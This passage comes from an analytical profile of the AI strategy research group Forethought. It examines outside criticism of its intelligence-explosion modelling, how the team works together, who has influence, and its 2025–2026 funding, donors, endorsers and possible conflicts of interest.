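Argument can expose errors in a model, though it can't show that the model describes the world. Davidson's forum comments contain a good example of such a correction. The economic modeller Parker Whitfill had estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour, which affects whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. Davidson pointed out that better software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as do more thinking. Whitfill replied that, on this view, one of his estimates was wrong, and he recalculated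 the elasticity of substitution as 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Below 1, a shortage of either input tends to hold back overall progress. He then worked out that if the returns to research were high enough for both kinds of efficiency, an explosion would follow either way, and said this had changed his mind.

An outside critic named Serhat has made the same point more forcefully on Manifund, a website where donors discuss projects in public and where Forethought raises money through its *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*. Serhat objected that the conclusions of Forethought's papers were stronger than their evidence. In the paper on a software intelligence explosion, the model predicts an explosion only if the returns to research exceed a certain threshold, and that threshold falls within the estimated range for computer vision,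 0.8 to 2.4. Serhat added that the paper on coups identifies plausible threats without establishing how likely each one is or how anyone could test the safeguards.

The objection about computer vision is partly fair, but Davidson claims only that an explosion is more likely than not, and a range that straddles the threshold does not contradict that. Serhat ends by asking what independently verifiable result would show that the research is working, and what finding would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its agenda was wrong. These questions are harder to answer. Two months later, nobody from Forethought had replied on the page. On the same page, Forethought lists the likely causes of its own failure, starting with research mistakes such as choosing the wrong frames or missing a crucial consideration. Its remedies are outside feedback and a strong internal culture of criticism,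 which is one reason the narrowness of the team matters so much.

Some outside feedback is favourable. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, said Forethought had raised several research areas that he and some collaborators had not previously considered or prioritised. His comment is evidence that Forethought influences people who run experiments, but not that its conclusions are correct.

### Working together

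Vaintrob wanted the team to get better at joint projects and at giving the right kind of feedback at the right time. Early in her time there, she spent a while on a rough calculation comparing Forethought's field with technical AI safety. She later thought the project was misguided, partly because she and a colleague had not properly agreed on what they were doing.

Dalton accepted that the example was mostly a failure, though it led her to write a useful post about the pitfalls of such calculations. He thought collaboration went well on average, and believed that most of Forethought's pieces had several authors. He said that drafts got weekly comments and that colleagues assessed one another at every retreat, and he wanted to make those assessments monthly.

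The publication lists support what he said about co-authorship. Forethought lists coauthors for Hadshar's four latest articles as of May 2025 and for four of the five that MacAskill published between late February and late April 2026. However, a shared byline is weak evidence that the work went smoothly. Vaintrob was also describing a difference in style, as her colleagues tended to write a coherent document, collect comments and write another, while she made more progress in long, loosely structured conversations. Taylor found the work very social, with two people often working at a whiteboard, so experiences differed even within a team of nine.

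### Who has influence

MacAskill is much better known than his colleagues, and he worried that people saw Forethought as "the Will MacAskill org" and thought they had to share his worldview to join. His list of disagreements was meant to correct that impression. Two months later, in a Christmas post about his donations, he included Forethought among the charities he would support, calling it "my own org!" Any cofounder might use that phrase to disclose an interest, but it shows how easily the impression arises.

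His formal position is not entirely clear. Forethought's Manifund page names him, Davidson and Dalton as part of its leadership team, but he and Davidson have the same job title that the 2025 listing offered to new recruits. From the titles alone, an applicant would think Dalton was the sole leader and the other two were ordinary senior staff.

The staff list also leaves out outside collaborators who shape the research. MacAskill wrote that outsiders probably could not tell how involved some affiliates and other collaborators were, in particular Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden. Finnveden co-wrote the paper on coups, and Vaintrob wrote that she had learned a lot from working with Cotton-Barratt. MacAskill did not say what Ord does, and someone who mainly discusses ideas in seminars would seldom be listed as an author. Forethought had only six researchers in 2025, so these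 three could easily have mattered as much as some of the staff.

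## Funding: amounts, donors and endorsers

Forethought is funded by donations. In late 2025 it reported raising $5.2 million in twelve months and planned to spend at least $4.1 million in 2026. Public grant records list a donor or grantmaker for only about $470,000 of its funding.

### From the launch to the 2025 appeal

When Forethought launched in March 2025, two wealthy donors had given it enough to operate at its existing size until about March 2026. The cofounders wanted another $1–2 million to hire more researchers, depend less on the two donors, and extend their funding to two years.

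They easily passed that target. In its late-2025 appeal on Manifund, Forethought put the past year's total at $5.2 million, "from a combination of private donors and institutions". Those twelve months began before the launch, so the total may include some of the first two donors' money. Very little of it can have passed through Forethought's old host, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), where its fund took in about £257,000, after some central charges, in the year to June 2025.

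Forethought's runway was still about a year, as it had been at the launch, because its plans grew along with its income. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the money in hand would last until mid-December 2026 on the baseline budget, which implies that Forethought expected to begin 2026 with nearly $4 million in cash or pledges.

The new appeal was for $3.9 million to fund a larger budget until June 2027. A more basic request, for $2.4 million, would cover the baseline budget until the same date. In Forethought's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dalton said the appeal came then because the hiring round had attracted strong applicants, and he thought Forethought might soon want to offer jobs or grants to more people than it could afford.

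### The 2026 budget

| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending in 2026 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Staff, full-time equivalent | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| Spending per full-time post | About $317,000 | About $318,000 |
| New money sought, to June 2027 | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |

A full-time equivalent counts two half-time posts as one. Spending per post is total spending divided by staff. It is much higher than even a senior research fellow's salary because it also covers programmes and overheads, which presumably include two offices, travel and events.

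The larger request exceeds the smaller one by $1.5 million, with $1 million for extra spending planned for 2026 and $500,000 to continue it through the first half of 2027. The expansion adds about three posts at almost the same cost per head as the existing ones, so it seems to fund mostly the same kind of work. Neither budget looks large enough for the heavy spending on computing power that Forethought described in July 2026 as one possible future.

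Forethought does not appear to have published the result of this appeal or launched another. On the original plan, its baseline funding would run out in mid-December 2026. It very probably raised more. In July it had fifteen staff, more than the baseline budget allowed for, and it was advertising another post and preparing to pilot an incubation programme. An organisation with five months' funding left would be unlikely to do all that.

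The first accounts due at Companies House won't settle the question, because they stop at the end of 2025.

### Grants with a name attached

The earliest named funder is Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $103,000 from him to Forethought Research for general support, including $40,000 awarded before the round ended. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants, so Forethought may not have received the full sum.

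The fund's twelve evaluators that year each estimated how much good successive amounts of money would do if given to each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. Software then turned these judgements into recommended grants, some of which he adjusted. The method favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a grant does not mean that the whole group approved. Forethought's share was about 0.3% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round.

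Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), addressed to other donors, also suggests how much more the evaluators would have given Forethought from a larger budget. Forethought would get another $80,000 if the round had $5 million more to give, and $170,000 if it had $15 million more. Both amounts are small compared with an appeal for $3.9 million.

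A larger amount came through Manifund's regranting programme. As Manifund (2025) explains, the programme gives each of a group of AI safety experts an independent budget of at least $100,000 to distribute. Five of these "regrantors" supported Forethought in February 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*:

| Regrantor | Grant |
|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $200,000 |
| Ethan Perez | $100,000 |
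| Alexandra Bates | $50,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | $5,000 |

Regrantors gave Forethought $365,000 in total, the most they gave to any project in that year's programme and more than a sixth of everything they gave. The $365,000 equals a little over one month of spending under Forethought's baseline budget.

Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. His grant to Forethought was far larger than the $5,000–$50,000 that Manifund describes as typical, and more than three times the next largest on his Manifund profile. He had asked Forethought to apply. In the comments on its Manifund appeal, he wrote that this kind of strategic thinking seemed to have a fantastic track record, that the work on AI-enabled coups had been somewhat influential, and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of the team. Grantmakers had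 also told him that large donors were unlikely to fill the funding gap.

He said he had not engaged much with Forethought's research and was relying mainly on people he respected. He didn't think the grant was critical, since Forethought already had a reasonable runway and the money would mostly make it more comfortable growing fast. He had found no better use for his budget, although he called that a minor factor. Forethought's Donate page quotes only his sentence about its "great work" and notes that it comes from a longer comment. A donor who reads only the quotation could easily mistake it for a specialist's assessment of the papers.

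Grant databases list a grant worth $348,993 from Open Philanthropy under the name Forethought Foundation. That grant went to MacAskill's earlier organisation, not the present Forethought. Some of the Foundation's leftover money may still have helped pay for the new project's first months, because both used the same fund at Effective Ventures.

### Endorsers who do not pay

Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors in their networks, but neither recommendation is itself a grant. Coefficient Giving's case is more puzzling because the organization directs large sums to AI safety, mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

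A reader of Forethought's Forum post asked why Coefficient Giving had not filled the funding gap with Good Ventures' money. Dalton replied that, as he understood it, Coefficient Giving was still excited about recommending Forethought but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that Forethought was not a good fit for the foundation's "specific preferences at the moment". He could not comment on the reasons. Nanda had heard much the same, and wrote that Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's former name) endorsed Forethought but could not fund it directly, for reasons he did not think were important.

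The refusal matters because Good Ventures could have covered the whole appeal by itself. Without it, Forethought mostly looks for private donors who already share its outlook, and Dalton wrote that these donors were not giving enough to easily fill the gap. The refusal was probably not a judgment on the research, since Coefficient Giving, which did the evaluation, kept recommending Forethought to others.

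Dalton called Forethought a good but high-variance bet, because it was young, expected most of its value to come from a few big successes, and wanted largely unrestricted money for research topics that might change. He also thought it was unclear how to estimate the value of its work, even roughly. Forethought offers donors examples of its influence rather than a figure for impact per dollar. It says that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as a main influence on a new ranking of the world's problems, and that its work led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, to found a venture capital firm focused on AI safety.

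On the same page, Zach Freitas-Groff, Longview's AI programme officer, praises the team and its influence on how AI companies think about coups. The page also quotes two people who don't work for the grantmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote that he would probably want to work at Forethought if he were not at the AI Futures Project. Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, called Forethought the best institution in the world for this kind of strategy research.

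These people know the subject well, but they are close to the team. Davidson and Browne came from the grantmaker that is now Coefficient Giving, and Longview and Forethought were both once projects of Effective Ventures. Vaintrob thought her colleagues had too readily adopted the ideas of some thinkers, including Carlsmith. His praise is good evidence that Forethought does well by the standards they share, but weaker evidence that those standards are right. The smaller regrantors had connections too. When Manifund announced Mangla as a regrantor, she was at Constellation, where Forethought has its Berkeley office, and she later worked at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

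### How a gift reaches Forethought

Forethought is not a UK charity, so it cannot claim Gift Aid, which lets British charities reclaim 25p of tax on each pound a taxpayer gives. Its charity-equivalent status in the United States makes it easy for American grantmakers to fund, but individual donors there must give to an American charity to get a tax deduction. Donors in both countries can get tax relief on their gifts by giving to an intermediary that passes the money on.

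Americans can make tax-deductible donations to support Forethought through Every.org. Sidhu-Brar explained under Forethought's post that Every.org collects these donations and then makes grants to Forethought. Legally, the donor gives to Every.org, and the company, Forethought Research, receives a grant. Forethought prefers this route for American gifts above $100,000.

Giving What We Can handles donations to Forethought from the US, the UK and the Netherlands. UK donors have been able to use Gift Aid since 1 December 2025, after a commenter on the Forum expressed surprise that a British organisation offered tax relief only to Americans. UK donations most likely go to Giving What We Can UK, which received a £4.9 million grant from Effective Ventures in the year to June 2025. A UK charity may fund a non-charity, provided the money pays for charitable work.

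Giving What We Can says it does not evaluate individual charities itself. It lists programmes that, based on public information, work on an important problem in a reasonably promising way. A listing there is therefore a much weaker endorsement than Longview's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Forethought Research itself as the recipient of Tallinn's grant, so the grant needed no intermediary.

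### Anonymous donors and independence

A reader commenting on the launch announcement asked why Forethought did not name its two donors, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI. Staff answered other questions in the thread, but nobody seems to have replied to this one.

Donors can have ordinary reasons for staying anonymous, such as avoiding requests for money. A moderator on Manifund recently removed a comment from Nanda's profile and reminded users not to ask regrantors for donations there. But the named grants total at most $468,000, counting Tallinn's in full, which is less than a tenth of what Forethought is known to have raised since late 2024. The public can't tell how many donors gave the rest.

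Forethought's 2025 appeal mentioned both private individuals and institutions as funders, but in November 2026 its About us page still attributed its funding to "private individuals". The difference may be only a matter of wording, because a gift that an American makes through Every.org, or that a wealthy person makes through a foundation, reaches Forethought as a grant from an institution. But someone who read only the website would not learn that institutions were involved.

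The most obvious possible conflict of interest involves AI companies. Forethought advises staff at leading companies on reducing the risks it has identified, and has advised companies on their model specs, which set out how an AI system should behave. At least two of its endorsers, Carlsmith and Nanda, work for such companies. There is no sign that any AI company funds Forethought, and Nanda's grant came from money that Manifund raised, not from Google. Some of Forethought's research is also awkward for these companies, since the paper on coups treats the head of an AI project as a possible plotter.

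When a reader asked about donations from the companies' employees, however, Sidhu-Brar said that Forethought was very happy to accept them at that point and was monitoring their share of its funding. He didn't state the share or any limit on it. These donations could become much larger. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and Nanda was already expecting a lot of money from Anthropic staff in late 2025.

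An employee who gives cash may still own shares, and would then gain or lose from some of the policies Forethought studies, such as whether the West should have a single AGI project. Such a donor would not necessarily try to influence the research, and Dalton asks for largely unrestricted gifts, which give donors no formal say over topics. But a large donor can decline to give again, and with about a year's runway, Forethought would soon be short of money. It could address much of this concern without naming anyone by publishing how much of its income comes from its largest donor and how much from people who work at AI companies.

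Forethought also now advises wealthy donors on their giving. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor argue that philanthropists should consider handing much of their giving over to other people, and discuss the worries donors might have about this. Their argument may well be right, but Forethought depends on wealthy donors and has an interest in who decides where their money goes.
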